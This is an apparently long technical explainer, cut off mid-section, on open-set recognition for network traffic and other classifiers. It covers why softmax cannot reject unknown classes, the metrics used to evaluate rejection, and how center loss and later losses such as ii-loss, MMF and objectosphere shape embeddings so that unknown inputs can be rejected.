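# Center loss and embedding distance for recognising unknown classes in network traffic and other classifiers

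## What open-set recognition asks of a traffic classifier

Open-set recognition means sorting inputs into known classes while rejecting any input that belongs to none of them. Network traffic classifiers face this problem because they label each connection with the application or type of attack behind it, and new applications and attacks keep appearing after training ends. A standard classifier cannot reject traffic from a new class, so it assigns one of the labels it was trained on.

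Center loss, a training penalty borrowed from face recognition, is one proposed remedy. It draws the examples of each known class into a tight cluster, so that an input far from every cluster can count as unknown. How well this works on traffic is disputed. Sharma, Saini and Behl (2026), in *The Split Protocol Decides the Result*, found that networks that placed the known applications further apart tended to be worse at rejecting unknown ones.

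### From packets to probabilities

Most of these classifiers label flows. A flow is the set of packets that two endpoints exchange in one connection. In practice, these packets share the same pair of addresses, pair of ports and protocol within some period of time (Rimmer, Nadeem and colleagues, 2022, *Open-World Network Intrusion Detection*). *SoK* (Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of encrypted-traffic classifiers, instead uses "flow" only for packets travelling in one direction and calls the two-way exchange a session. Encryption hides what the packets carry but not their sizes, directions or timings.

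*Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers* (Abbasi, 2026) describes a small classifier whose known classes are 102 web services on the Czech national research network. Its input is the size, direction and timing of a flow's first 30 packets, plus 44 summary numbers such as a histogram of packet sizes. Three convolutional layers, which slide small learned filters along the packet sequence, process the packet data, and a separate layer processes the summary numbers. A shared layer then merges the two results into 128 numbers. These layers form the encoder, and the 128 numbers are the flow's embedding.

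Abbasi leaves server names, IP addresses and ports out of the input. Including them would make the task misleadingly easy. On one collection of 5G recordings, Sharma and colleagues gave a decision tree only the server address, and it classified the type of service almost perfectly as long as flows from the same recordings appeared in both training and test data.

The last step is a linear layer. It holds a weight vector $w_c$ and a bias $b_c$ for each known class $c$, and turns the embedding $h$ into one score per class, the logit $z_c = w_c \cdot h + b_c$. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

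$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

The flow receives the label with the highest probability.

### Why softmax cannot answer "none of these"

The softmax denominator sums over the known classes only, so their probabilities always add up to one, leaving none for an unknown class. Adding the same constant to every logit also does not change the probabilities, so logits of 3, 0 and −3 give the same probabilities as 103, 100 and 97.

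In a toy example, the embedding has two dimensions and the known classes are video, messaging and gaming. Their weight vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), with no biases, and the training flows gather around class centres at (3, 0), (0, 3) and (−3, −3).

| Flow | Embedding | Logits | Softmax probabilities | Distance to nearest class centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical video flow | (3, 0) | 3, 0, −3 | 0.950, 0.047, 0.002 | 0 |
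| Unknown application, far out | (12, 6) | 12, 6, −18 | 0.998, 0.002, 0.000 | 10.8 |
| Unknown application, at the origin | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 3.0 |

The far-out flow resembles nothing in the training data, yet softmax gives it a higher video probability than a typical video flow. A cut-off on the highest class probability would reject the flow at the origin, but any cut-off strict enough to reject the far-out flow would also reject typical video flows.

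Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) showed in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that this also happens beyond the toy example. Networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive values through and turn negative ones into zero, almost always become highly confident far from their training data. Their confidence approaches 1 as an input is multiplied by larger and larger factors.

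Real unknown inputs may not end up that far out. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) argues that two-dimensional pictures are misleading because a deep network filters its input for the features that matter to its task, and an unfamiliar input may contain few of them. In *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (2018), Dhamija, Günther and Boult trained a network on handwritten digits and then fed it characters from the Devanagari script. The unknown characters often had shorter embeddings than the digits, as this argument would predict, but most of them still received a high softmax probability for some digit.

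Softmax confidence is a usable but weak signal for detecting traffic from unknown applications. Sharma and colleagues compared a softmax rule with a rule based on embedding distance, setting the thresholds so that both accepted the same share of known flows. The softmax rule accepted 61% of flows from unknown applications, while the distance rule accepted 34%. Both rules used the same embedding, so the gap comes from the scoring.

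### Open-space risk

Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, gave the problem its standard formal statement. They started from the observation that a linear classifier cuts the space of inputs into unbounded regions, so that a point extremely far from every training example still gets a label. The part of the space far from the training data they called open space. Open-space risk is the fraction of a class's territory that lies there. For a single class, let $f(x) = 1$ where the classifier assigns the class and 0 elsewhere. Then

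$$R_O(f) = \frac{\int_{O} f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_O} f(x)\,dx}$$

where $O$ is the open space and $S_O$ is a ball large enough to contain both $O$ and the training examples of the class.

The toy classifier does badly by this measure. Softmax gives video a wedge of about 108 degrees, which covers about 379 square units within 20 units of the origin. If "near the training data" means within 2 units of the video centre, only 12.6 of those square units qualify, and the other 97% of the area is open space. Accepting a flow as video only within those 2 units reduces the risk to zero.

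A classifier could also avoid open space by shrinking the region it assigns to each class to almost nothing. Scheirer and colleagues therefore define open-set recognition as minimising $R_O(f) + \lambda_r R_E(f)$, where $R_E$ is the error on the training data and the constant $\lambda_r$ balances the two terms. They present their formula for $R_O$ as only one possibility, and its value depends on what counts as near and on the size of the ball.

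Limiting distance in a neural network's embedding removes open space from the embedding but not from the space of possible flows, because the encoder may map a very strange flow close to a class centre. Distance-based rejection depends on this being rare.

Scheirer and colleagues also proposed measuring a test's openness as $1 - \sqrt{2N_{\text{train}}/(N_{\text{test}} + N_{\text{target}})}$, where the three terms are the numbers of classes in training, in testing and to be identified. Abbasi's test has 102 known services and 19 unknown ones, so its openness is only 4%. The formula doesn't include how closely the unknown classes resemble the known ones, which also affects difficulty, as Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2020) note in *Class Anchor Clustering*. Abbasi accounts for this by dividing the unknown services into "far" ones, whose whole category (search engines, social media) is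 absent from training, and "near" ones, whose category is still represented.

### Why security needs rejection

*Outside the Closed World* (Sommer and Paxson, 2010) argues that machine learning is good at finding activity similar to something already seen, while an intrusion detector is supposed to find attacks that nobody has seen before. Ordinary classification makes a closed-world assumption, which is that the training data cover every class the classifier will encounter. Attackers have a strong incentive to violate this assumption. Rimmer and colleagues report that industry has still traditionally favoured closed-world detectors for their predictability and high detection rates. According to *Open-World Darknet Traffic Recognition Under Leave-One-Service-Out Evaluation* (2026), most studies of darknet traffic also still assume that every service category is present in training.

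Anomaly detection drops the assumption by training on normal traffic alone and flagging whatever deviates from it. *A Novel Contrastive Loss for Zero-Day Network Intrusion Detection* (Wilkie, Hindy and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with an ordinary neural network trained to separate malicious from benign flows. The comparison uses Lycos2017, a public collection of 1.8 million flows, with two attack classes kept out of training. For attack types in its training data, the network gave a random malicious flow a higher score than a random benign one more than 99.9% of the time. For the two absent types the figure was 53%, barely better than chance. For one of them, an exploit called Heartbleed, it was 7%, meaning the network usually scored those attacks as more benign than the benign traffic. The best detector trained on benign traffic alone scored about 94% on both familiar and unfamiliar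 attacks. Two absent classes are a thin basis for an average, but the pattern is what one would expect from Sommer and Paxson's argument.

An anomaly detector has only one class, so it cannot distinguish a port scan from a password-guessing attack. It also raises alerts for unusual but harmless traffic. An open-set classifier assigns traffic to known classes but can also reject traffic that fits none of them.

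Some designers instead train on background samples, which are examples from outside the known classes that stand in for the unknown ones. This approach depends on how well the samples represent the unknown classes. When Dhamija and colleagues added Latin letters to their digit network as an extra background class, most Devanagari characters fell into that class, but many still overlapped with the digits. A collection of background traffic can hardly represent attacks that do not exist yet.

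Center loss and its relatives can do without background samples. Training pulls the embeddings of each known class towards a class centre, a vector $\mu_c$ that represents the class. Ordinary softmax training does not guarantee such clusters, as Miller and colleagues point out, because many different sets of logits produce the same probabilities. For a new flow $x$, with encoder $f$, the rejection score is the distance to the nearest centre,

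$$s(x) = \min_c \lVert f(x) - \mu_c \rVert$$

and the classifier reports the flow as unknown if $s(x)$ exceeds a threshold $\theta$. Otherwise the flow gets the label of the nearest centre. In the toy case, a threshold of 2 rejects both unknown flows and keeps the typical video flow. Choosing the threshold in a real network is much harder, not least because attacks are rare.

### Measuring success

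An open-set classifier can fail by accepting unknown inputs, rejecting known ones, or accepting known ones under the wrong label. No single measure captures all three equally well.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the most common metric. It equals the probability that a random unknown input gets a higher rejection score than a random known one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It needs no threshold, which makes papers easier to compare, but it averages over many thresholds that no operator would use and doesn't measure whether known inputs get the right labels. In intrusion detection, AUROC often refers to separating malicious from benign flows, not unknown from known inputs, as in the Lycos2017 figures.

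The false-accept rate is the share of unknown inputs that the classifier accepts at a fixed threshold, usually the one at which it accepts 95% of known inputs.

The open-set classification rate, or OSCR, brings the labels back in. Dhamija and colleagues introduced it as a curve with two quantities, both computed at every threshold. One is the false-accept rate. The other is the correct classification rate, the share of known inputs that the classifier both accepts and labels correctly:

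$$\mathrm{CCR}(\theta) = \frac{|\{x \text{ known} : s(x) \le \theta \text{ and the label is correct}\}|}{|\{x \text{ known}\}|}$$

Where the classifier accepts every unknown input, the curve reaches ordinary accuracy on the known classes, as *GHOST* (2025) notes. Some papers report only the area under the curve. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024) objects that the curves of different methods can cover different ranges, and that the area doesn't help an operator pick a threshold.

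OpenAUC is a single number with a similar aim. It is the probability that, for a random pair of one known and one unknown input, the known input gets both the correct label and the lower rejection score. Wilkie and colleagues compute it as accuracy on the known classes multiplied by AUROC. The two versions agree only if misclassified known inputs have the same rejection scores as correctly classified ones, but misclassified inputs usually have higher scores. If accuracy and AUROC are both 0.9, and the misclassified known inputs have the same rejection scores as unknown ones, the product is 0.81 while the pairwise definition gives 0.85. At the accuracies above 0.99 that Wilkie and colleagues report, the difference is negligible.

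Macro-F1 measures how well a classifier labels its inputs. For each class, F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of inputs given the class's label that belong to it) and recall (the share of the class's inputs that receive its label), and macro-F1 is the plain average over the classes. This matters for traffic because class sizes differ enormously. Lycos2017 has over a million benign flows, and its smallest attack class has 11. A classifier could miss all 11 with almost no loss of accuracy, but in macro-F1 that class counts as much as benign traffic. Macro-F1 computed only on known classes does not measure rejection, so some papers adapt it. *FungiTastic* (2024), an image benchmark, reports a separate F1 for the unknown class. *An In-Depth Study on Open-Set Camera Model Identification* (2019) counts wrong acceptances and wrong rejections as errors of the known classes, but does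 not count correct rejections as successes.

"FPR at 95% TPR", the false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate, is easy to misread because its meaning depends on which inputs count as positive. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) treats known inputs as positives, so its FPR is the false-accept rate. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) treats unknown inputs as positives, so its FPR is the share of known inputs that the detector wrongly rejects when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the unknown ones.

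*Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) points out that papers cite one another while switching between the two meanings without explanation, and it reports figures under both for the same detector. With photographs of everyday objects as the known classes and images of textures as the unknown ones, the detector accepted 46% of the unknown images by the first meaning and rejected 67% of the known ones by the second. With house numbers as the unknown images, the figures were 25% and 19%. The first figure was now the larger, so no simple correction converts one into the other.

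Traffic papers also differ on which class counts as positive. Abbasi treats known flows as positives, so a low false-positive rate means that few unknown services are accepted as known. Wilkie and colleagues treat attacks as positives, so their rate of 0.005 on the two attack classes absent from training means that about one benign flow in 200 raises an alarm when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the attacks.

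## How center loss works

In 2016, Wen, Zhang and colleagues proposed center loss in *A Discriminative Feature Learning Approach for Deep Face Recognition*. Face recognition was already an open-set problem, because a system usually has to recognise people who weren't among the thousands in its training photographs. The training labels don't cover these people, so the system compares embeddings instead. To verify an identity, it accepts two photographs as the same person if their embeddings are similar enough. To identify someone, it finds the most similar embedding in a gallery of enrolled faces.

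This requires more of the encoder than classification does. In *SphereFace*, Liu, Wen and colleagues (2017) write that, ideally, the largest distance between two embeddings of one person should be smaller than the smallest distance between embeddings of different people. Softmax training can fall far short of this. In the toy classifier with video, messaging and gaming, embeddings at (1, 0) and (9, 0) both get the label video, and an embedding at (0, 1) gets the label messaging. Even if all three labels are correct, the two video flows are 8 units apart, while the first is only 1.4 units from the messaging flow.

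### The loss and its update rule

Center loss penalises each training example for its distance from its class centre. Networks train on mini-batches, small groups of examples that they process together before each update. For a mini-batch of $m$ examples, let $h_i$ be the embedding of example $i$, $y_i$ its class and $\mu_{y_i}$ the centre of that class. Then

$$L_C = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \lVert h_i - \mu_{y_i} \rVert^2, \qquad \frac{\partial L_C}{\partial h_i} = h_i - \mu_{y_i}$$

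The gradient points from the centre to the embedding, so a training step pulls the embedding straight towards its centre, and the pull grows in proportion to the distance.

The centres have to move as well, because the embeddings keep changing during training. Ideally each centre would be the mean embedding of all the training examples in its class, but recomputing that mean at every step would require running the whole training set through the encoder each time. Wen and colleagues use only the examples in the current mini-batch:

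$$\Delta\mu_j = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m} \delta(y_i = j)\,(\mu_j - h_i)}{1 + \sum_{i=1}^{m} \delta(y_i = j)}, \qquad \mu_j \leftarrow \mu_j - \alpha\,\Delta\mu_j$$

Here $\delta(y_i = j)$ is 1 if example $i$ belongs to class $j$ and 0 otherwise, so the denominator is one more than the number of examples from that class in the mini-batch. The extra 1 avoids a division by zero when there are no such examples, in which case the centre does not change. The rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, limits how far a few mislabelled examples can move a centre.

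Suppose a class has its centre at (2, 0), the mini-batch contains two of its examples, with embeddings (3, 1) and (1, 0), and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The differences $\mu - h$ are (−1, −1) and (1, 0), which add up to (0, −1). Dividing by 1 + 2 gives $\Delta\mu$ = (0, −0.33), and the new centre is

$$(2, 0) - 0.5 \times (0, -0.33) \approx (2, 0.17)$$

The centre has moved a third of the way towards the mean of the two embeddings, (2, 0.5). With $n$ examples in the mini-batch, it moves a fraction $\alpha n/(1+n)$ of the way. Moving the centre alone lowers the center loss on these two examples from 1.5 to 1.36. In the same step, the gradients (1, 1) and (−1, 0) pull the two embeddings towards the old centre.

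The full training objective adds center loss to the softmax loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that softmax gives to the correct class:

$$L = L_S + \lambda L_C = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p_{i,y_i} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \lVert h_i - \mu_{y_i} \rVert^2$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of center loss, and $\lambda = 0$ gives ordinary softmax training. Each step updates the encoder with the gradient of the combined loss, the classifier weights with the gradient of the softmax loss only, and the centres with the rule above.

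Wen and colleagues use the centres to train their face recognition system, then keep only the encoder, since the people in the training set no longer matter. A traffic classifier that rejects flows by their distance to the nearest centre has to keep the centres too.

Some implementations delay center loss. *Learning Deep Convolutional Embeddings for Face Representation* (2017) first trains with softmax alone, on the grounds that the embeddings and centres are meaningless at the start, so pulling them together would bias the network.

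### Why center loss needs softmax

Center loss is zero whenever every embedding equals its class centre. This is true of ten well-separated clusters that have each shrunk to a point, but also of an encoder that outputs zero for every input, with all ten centres at zero, which requires learning nothing about the classes. Shrinking all embeddings and centres towards zero steadily lowers the loss, and halving them cuts it to a quarter. Wen and colleagues warn that a network trained on center loss alone will end up with embeddings and centres at zero.

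The softmax term makes this outcome expensive. If all inputs have the same embedding, they all get the same probabilities, and with $n$ equally common classes the softmax loss cannot fall below $\ln n$ per example. That is 2.3 for ten digits and about 9.8 for the 17,189 people in the face training data. The gradient shows how softmax keeps classes apart:

$$\frac{\partial L_S}{\partial h_i} = \sum_j p_{i,j}\, w_j - w_{y_i}$$

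A training step therefore pushes an embedding towards the weight vector of its own class and away from those of the other classes, most strongly for classes with high softmax probabilities. For a video flow at the origin of the toy embedding, where each class has probability 1/3, the push is (1, 0), which has length 1. At (3, 0), where softmax gives video a probability of 0.95, the push has length 0.07.

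Softmax loss pushes hard where classes overlap and hardly at all on examples it classifies with confidence, whereas center loss pulls hardest on examples far from their centre, however well softmax classifies them. Center loss also opposes the outward drift of embeddings that softmax loss alone would allow. This drift occurs because, as *Feature Incay for Representation Regularization* (2017) notes, lengthening the embedding of a correctly classified example always reduces its softmax loss.

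Guo and Zhang (2017), in *One-shot Face Recognition by Promoting Underrepresented Classes*, found that training too long with center loss made the embeddings too short and gave worse results than training without center loss.

### Experiments on digits and faces

Wen and colleagues illustrated the effect on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They gave a convolutional network a two-dimensional embedding so that they could plot it directly, though real systems use hundreds of dimensions. With softmax alone, straight boundaries separated the ten digits, but the examples of each digit were widely scattered. With center loss, the examples of each digit clustered around their centre, and $\lambda$ controlled how tightly.

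Center loss changed the plot of the embeddings much more than it changed accuracy. Qi and Su (2017), in *Contrastive-center loss for deep neural networks*, trained the same two-dimensional network and measured 98.8% accuracy with softmax and 98.94% with center loss added. A small gain is expected, since center loss mostly rearranges examples that softmax already classifies correctly.

For the face experiment, Wen and colleagues trained three copies of one network, with 512-dimensional embeddings, on 0.7 million photographs of 17,189 people. They removed everyone who appeared in the test sets. One copy used softmax loss alone. Another added contrastive loss, which compares pairs of photographs, and the third added center loss with $\lambda = 0.003$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. In the tests on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) and YouTube Faces, the network must decide whether two photographs or two videos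 show the same person. MegaFace is harder because the network must find the right match among a million photographs of strangers. For MegaFace, Wen and colleagues trained the three copies on a smaller set of 0.49 million photographs.

| Training loss | LFW | YouTube Faces | MegaFace: right person ranked first | MegaFace: same-person pairs accepted when one in a million different-person pairs is accepted |
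|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 97.37% | 91.1% | 41.9% | 41.3% |
| Softmax + contrastive | 99.10% | 93.8% | 57.2% | 70.0% |
| Softmax + center | 99.28% | 94.9% | 65.2% | 76.5% |

On the 6,000 LFW pairs, center loss cut errors from about 158 to 43. It made only about 11 fewer errors than contrastive loss, but its lead on MegaFace was wide. Center loss also trained faster than contrastive loss, taking 14 hours instead of 22, partly because it doesn't need pairs of examples.

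In Qi and Su's separate run on LFW, with a different network and 0.46 million training photographs, center loss raised accuracy from 97.47% to 98.55%. This gain is about half as large as in the original experiment.

None of the test people were in the training data, so these results show that center loss improved the embeddings of classes the network had never seen. This is only indirect evidence that it helps reject unknown traffic. A face system always has another photograph of the person to compare with, but an unknown application has no reference flow, so its flows can only be compared with the centres of the known classes. Wen and colleagues did not measure the distance from a new face to the training centres. They also compared faces by the angle between embeddings after principal component analysis, although center loss uses straight-line distance.

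In *Center Contrastive Loss for Metric Learning*, Cai, Xiong and Tian (2023) plotted two-dimensional embeddings of MNIST digits and found that the center-loss clusters were distinct by straight-line distance but hard to tell apart by angle. A rejection rule for a network trained with center loss should therefore probably use straight-line distance.

Wen and colleagues also varied $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.1 with $\alpha$ fixed at 0.5. Accuracy on LFW was poor at $\lambda = 0$ and largely stable over a wide range of positive values. When they fixed $\lambda$ at 0.003 and varied $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 1, accuracy was similarly stable. However, LFW pairs are an easy test, and later results on harder ones were less reassuring.

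Later research complicates the premise that softmax training leaves classes loosely clustered. *BCE vs. CE in Deep Feature Learning* (2025) summarises work on neural collapse, which Papyan and colleagues described in 2020. In neural collapse, when softmax training continues long enough, the training embeddings of each class shrink to a single point and the class centres spread out at equal and maximal angles. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) studies this pattern in a simplified model that treats the embeddings as free variables and adds weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

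Training with softmax loss all the way to its minimum therefore already produces the compactness that center loss aims for, at least on the training data. The face networks probably stopped well before that minimum, since they trained for 28,000 steps of 256 photographs, or about ten passes through the data. Center loss may have helped partly by making the features compact sooner than softmax alone would, but testing this would require much longer softmax runs.

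### What the 2019 study changed

Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) revised the method in *A Comprehensive Study on Center Loss for Deep Face Recognition*. Some of the changes were minor. Both losses became averages over the mini-batch instead of sums. The 1 in the denominator of the centre update became a tiny constant, so the centre now moves the same fraction of the way towards the mean of its examples however many the mini-batch contains. That fraction is the network's general learning rate, which replaced $\alpha$. At the initial rate of 0.1, the centre in the worked example would move from (2, 0) to (2, 0.05).

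A bigger change in the 2019 version was to stop learning the centres separately. In a trained network, the weight vector $w_j$ and the centre $\mu_j$ of a class point in similar directions, because the softmax loss is lower when $w_j \cdot h$ is large and center loss is lower when $h$ is close to $\mu_j$. The 2019 version therefore sets $\mu_j = \gamma_j w_j$, so only the scaling factors $\gamma_j$, or a single $\gamma$ shared by all classes, need to be learned. For 7,994 people and 512 dimensions, this replaces about 4.1 million learned numbers with 7,994 or with one.

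The other big change turned the centre from a point into a ball of radius $\rho$. Photographs of one person differ in age, pose and lighting, and forcing them all onto one point asks too much of the encoder. An embedding at distance $d$ from its centre now costs

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\max(0,\, d - \rho)^2$$

so embeddings inside the ball cost nothing.

The study tested these changes under conditions closer to open-set recognition. One test on LFW measures how often the system both accepts a photograph of an enrolled person and names that person correctly, at the threshold where it accepts 1% of strangers. This corresponds to one point on an OSCR curve. Softmax alone scored 63.9%. Adding plain center loss with $\lambda = 0.01$ raised the score only to 64.7%, although it raised accuracy on the ordinary LFW pairs from 98.4% to 99.3%. The best value of $\lambda$ for this test gave 73.1%, about eight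 points more than the value that looked ideal on pairs.

With $\lambda$ still at 0.01, widening the ball from $\rho = 0$ to $\rho = 25$ steadily raised the score from 64.7% to 79.3%. The average distance from an embedding to its centre rose from 12 to 25, but the distance of the farthest embeddings fell from 3.3 to 2.3 times the average. Having fewer extreme outliers seems to have mattered more than having the tightest possible clusters. Sharing the centres with the classifier weights gave a still higher score, up to 83.6%.

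On IJB-A, a set of photographs and videos of 500 people, the study again measured how often the system identified enrolled people correctly:

| Training loss | 1% of strangers accepted | 10% of strangers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 76.6% | 89.7% |
| + plain center loss | 71.2% | 92.1% |
| + center loss with $\rho = 5$ | 81.9% | 94.5% |
| + center loss with shared centres | 84.6% | 95.2% |
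| + both changes | 86.7% | 95.3% |

At the stricter threshold, plain center loss did worse than training without center loss. Systems that must rarely accept strangers use such thresholds, so the revisions matter to anyone applying the method to security.

By then, face recognition was already moving to losses such as SphereFace, which require an embedding to be closer in angle, by a set margin, to its own class's weight vector than to any other class's. In the 2019 study, SphereFace scored 91.3% on the LFW test with strangers, and adding the improved center loss raised this only to 91.5%. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025) describes margin-based softmax losses as dominant, and *FunFace* (2026) reports that modern face models mostly use some form of softmax loss. Center loss is still used in other fields. *C²T-OpenMax* (2026), which recognises Wi-Fi devices by their radio signals,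 adds it to the softmax loss in nearly its original form before fitting a rejection rule.

### What center loss leaves out

The gradient of center loss for an embedding depends only on the centre of its own class, so it doesn't push the centres of different classes apart. The softmax loss separates the classes, but its gradient shrinks once the model classifies the training examples with confidence.

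Qi and Su also claim that the centres barely move during training, so centres that start close together stay close together, but this seems overstated. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a centre moves a quarter of the way towards the embedding each time its class appears once in a mini-batch. After 20 such updates, only about 0.3% of its starting position would remain. The 2019 study found no difference between two ways of initialising the centres.

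A subtler limit is that rescaling can reduce center loss without changing the logits. Suppose we divide every embedding and every centre by a factor $k > 1$, multiply the classifier weights by $k$, and keep any biases the same. The logits do not change, because $(k w_c) \cdot (h/k) = w_c \cdot h$, so the softmax loss stays the same, but center loss falls by a factor of $k^2$. The table shows this for a video flow in the toy classifier, with $k = 10$.

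| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding of the flow | (4, 1) | (0.4, 0.1) |
| Video centre | (3, 0) | (0.3, 0) |
| Logits | 4, 1, −5 | 4, 1, −5 |
| Softmax loss | 0.049 | 0.049 |
| Center loss | 1 | 0.01 |
| Distance to own centre ÷ distance between video and messaging centres | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The total loss has dropped, but the flow is no closer to its centre relative to the other classes. A rejection rule would make the same decisions if we divided its threshold by 10, so AUROC would not change. A falling center loss is therefore weak evidence of better clusters.

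Raw distances between centres also cannot show which network separates classes better unless the spread of each class is known. For example, Qi and Su measured the centres of digit classes 10 to 15 units from their common mean under center loss, and about 50 units under their own loss, which also pushes centres apart.

Weight decay limits the shrinking of the embeddings, because it penalises larger classifier weights. Sharing the centres with the classifier weights does not prevent the shrinking, because $\gamma$ can shrink by $k^2$ to compensate. Fixing the length of the embeddings prevents it. Cai and colleagues scale embeddings and centres to length 1. Then $\lVert h - \mu \rVert^2 = 2 - 2\,\mu \cdot h$, so the nearest centre by straight-line distance is also the nearest by angle.

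Center loss is computed only on training examples from known classes, so it constrains where those examples land but not where unknown inputs do. This is its most important omission for open-set recognition. Suppose the known classes are video and messaging, and packet size alone tells them apart. An encoder that uses only packet size could then place every training flow exactly on its class centre, giving a center loss of zero. An unknown file-transfer application with packets as large as video's would also land on the video centre and get a rejection score of 0.

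## Losses that also fix where the class centres go

Several later losses still pull samples toward their class centres, as center loss does, but also control where those centres go. Some only move the centres apart. Others keep the known classes away from the middle of the embedding space, because unknown inputs often land there.

### Pushing the centres apart

Contrastive-center loss, from Qi and Su, divides each embedding's squared distance to its own centre by the sum of its squared distances to all the other centres:

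$$L_{CC} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\lVert h_i - \mu_{y_i} \rVert^2}{\sum_{j \neq y_i} \lVert h_i - \mu_j \rVert^2 + \delta}$$

The constant $\delta$, which Qi and Su set to 1, prevents division by zero. Training pulls each embedding towards its own centre and pushes it away from the others. The other centres also move away from the embedding, so the classes spread out.

The division mostly prevents the network from lowering the loss by shrinking the embeddings and centres together, as it can with center loss. For the video flow at (4, 1) in the toy classifier, the tenfold shrinking that nearly eliminated center loss lowers contrastive-center loss only from 0.0116 to 0.0054. With $\delta = 0$, the loss would not fall at all.

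Qi and Su tested the loss on known-class accuracy and face verification, where it beat center loss by small margins. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, its accuracy was 92.45%, compared with 92.1% for center loss. They didn't test how well it rejects unknown classes.

One weakness is the sum in the denominator. A messaging centre very close to the video centre hardly matters if the gaming centre is far away, because the large distance dominates. Hassen and Chan (2018), in *Learning a Neural-network-based Representation for Open Set Recognition*, avoid this by counting only the two closest centres. Their ii-loss is the spread within classes minus the smallest separation between classes:

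$$L_{ii} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert h_i - \mu_{y_i} \rVert^2 - \min_{a \neq b} \lVert \mu_a - \mu_b \rVert^2$$

Each class centre here is the mean embedding of that class in the mini-batch, recomputed from the whole training set when training ends. Hassen and Chan expect unknown inputs to fall into the wider gaps between known classes. Their rejection score is the squared distance to the nearest centre, the same distance used in training.

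Rescaling can also lower this loss, but by enlarging the embeddings rather than shrinking them. If the spread is 2 and the smallest squared separation is 18, the loss is −16. Doubling every embedding makes it 8 − 72 = −64, although the classes are no easier to tell apart. Jia and Chan (2020) build on ii-loss in *MMF* and apply batch normalisation, which rescales the outputs of each layer, to stop the embeddings from growing too large.

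Hassen and Chan developed ii-loss for malware but also tested it on MNIST digits, with six digits known and four unknown. Over 30 runs, the average AUROC was 0.928 for softmax training, 0.959 for ii-loss and 0.948 for the two combined.

### Why unknown inputs gather near the origin

The other losses rely on a difference in length, or magnitude, between the embeddings of known and unknown inputs. Dhamija and colleagues measured these lengths in their digit network, which had two-dimensional embeddings. After ordinary softmax training, the embeddings of digits had an average length of 94.9, and those of unknown images 32.3.

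Xia, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial Location Constraint Prototype Loss for Open Set Recognition*, use the way convolutional layers work to explain where unknown inputs fall in the embedding space. Each learned filter acts as a template for a pattern in the known classes and responds weakly to anything else. An unknown input matches few templates, so its embedding lies near the origin. When they gave a network trained on digits a picture of a cat, the outputs of its last convolutional layer were weaker than for a 2 or an 8.

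Unknown inputs tend to have shorter embeddings than known ones, but there are many exceptions. In the digit network, the standard deviations of embedding length were 27 for digits and 18 for unknown images, so the two groups overlap. Xia and colleagues found that almost all unknown images lay closer to the middle than the known ones when the embedding had two dimensions, but only most did when it had 128. *Open-Set Face Recognition with Maximal Entropy and Objectosphere Loss* (2023) reports that background samples peaked near zero but occurred at all lengths. Faces from the harder IJB-C collection also had shorter embeddings than faces from LFW, so a short embedding can mean a poor-quality image of a known class.

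The template explanation may also fit traffic poorly. Pixel values have a fixed range, but an attack flow can have a duration or byte count far outside the range in the training data, and its embedding may then have a very large norm.

*Understanding Open-Set Recognition by Jacobian Norm of Representation* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2022) gives a different explanation of why training on known classes alone separates unknown ones. The Jacobian norm measures how strongly the embedding responds to small changes in the input. According to the paper's analysis, pulling the examples of each known class together lowers this norm for known inputs, while pushing the classes apart raises it for unknown inputs. This explanation doesn't require unknown inputs to lie near the origin.

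Jia and Chan's MMF (min max feature) extension applies the small-magnitude observation directly. It is a term that they add to another loss, such as softmax loss or ii-loss. If $\mu_{cj}$ is coordinate $j$ of the mean embedding of class $c$, then

$$L_{MMF} = \max_c \min_j |\mu_{cj}| - \min_c \max_j |\mu_{cj}|$$

Minimising the second part of the loss raises the largest coordinate of every class, which moves the known classes away from the origin. Jia and Chan found that this also lengthened the mean embedding of the unknown inputs, so the first part lowers the smallest coordinates to compensate.

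With softmax loss on MNIST, MMF raised the average AUROC over 30 runs from 0.926 to 0.948, and with ii-loss from 0.958 to 0.965. It gave a statistically significant gain in 16 of 24 comparisons, which covered three losses, four datasets and two ways of measuring the area under the ROC curve. The evidence for the first part of the formula is weaker. With softmax loss on MNIST, raising the largest coordinates alone gave an AUROC of 0.952, slightly better than the full extension.

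Jia and Chan's evidence that unknown inputs have small coordinates is also weaker than it looks, because they averaged the embeddings of four unknown digits into one vector. Embeddings that point in different directions partly cancel, so their mean is short even if each embedding is long.

### Objectosphere: shrinking unknown inputs with background samples

Dhamija and colleagues go further and train the network to give unknown inputs short embeddings. This requires background samples. Their first step, the entropic open-set loss, keeps the softmax loss for known examples. For background samples it rewards equal probabilities for all $C$ known classes:

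$$J_E(x) = \begin{cases} -\log p_c & \text{if } x \text{ belongs to known class } c \\ -\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} \log p_c & \text{if } x \text{ is a background sample} \end{cases}$$

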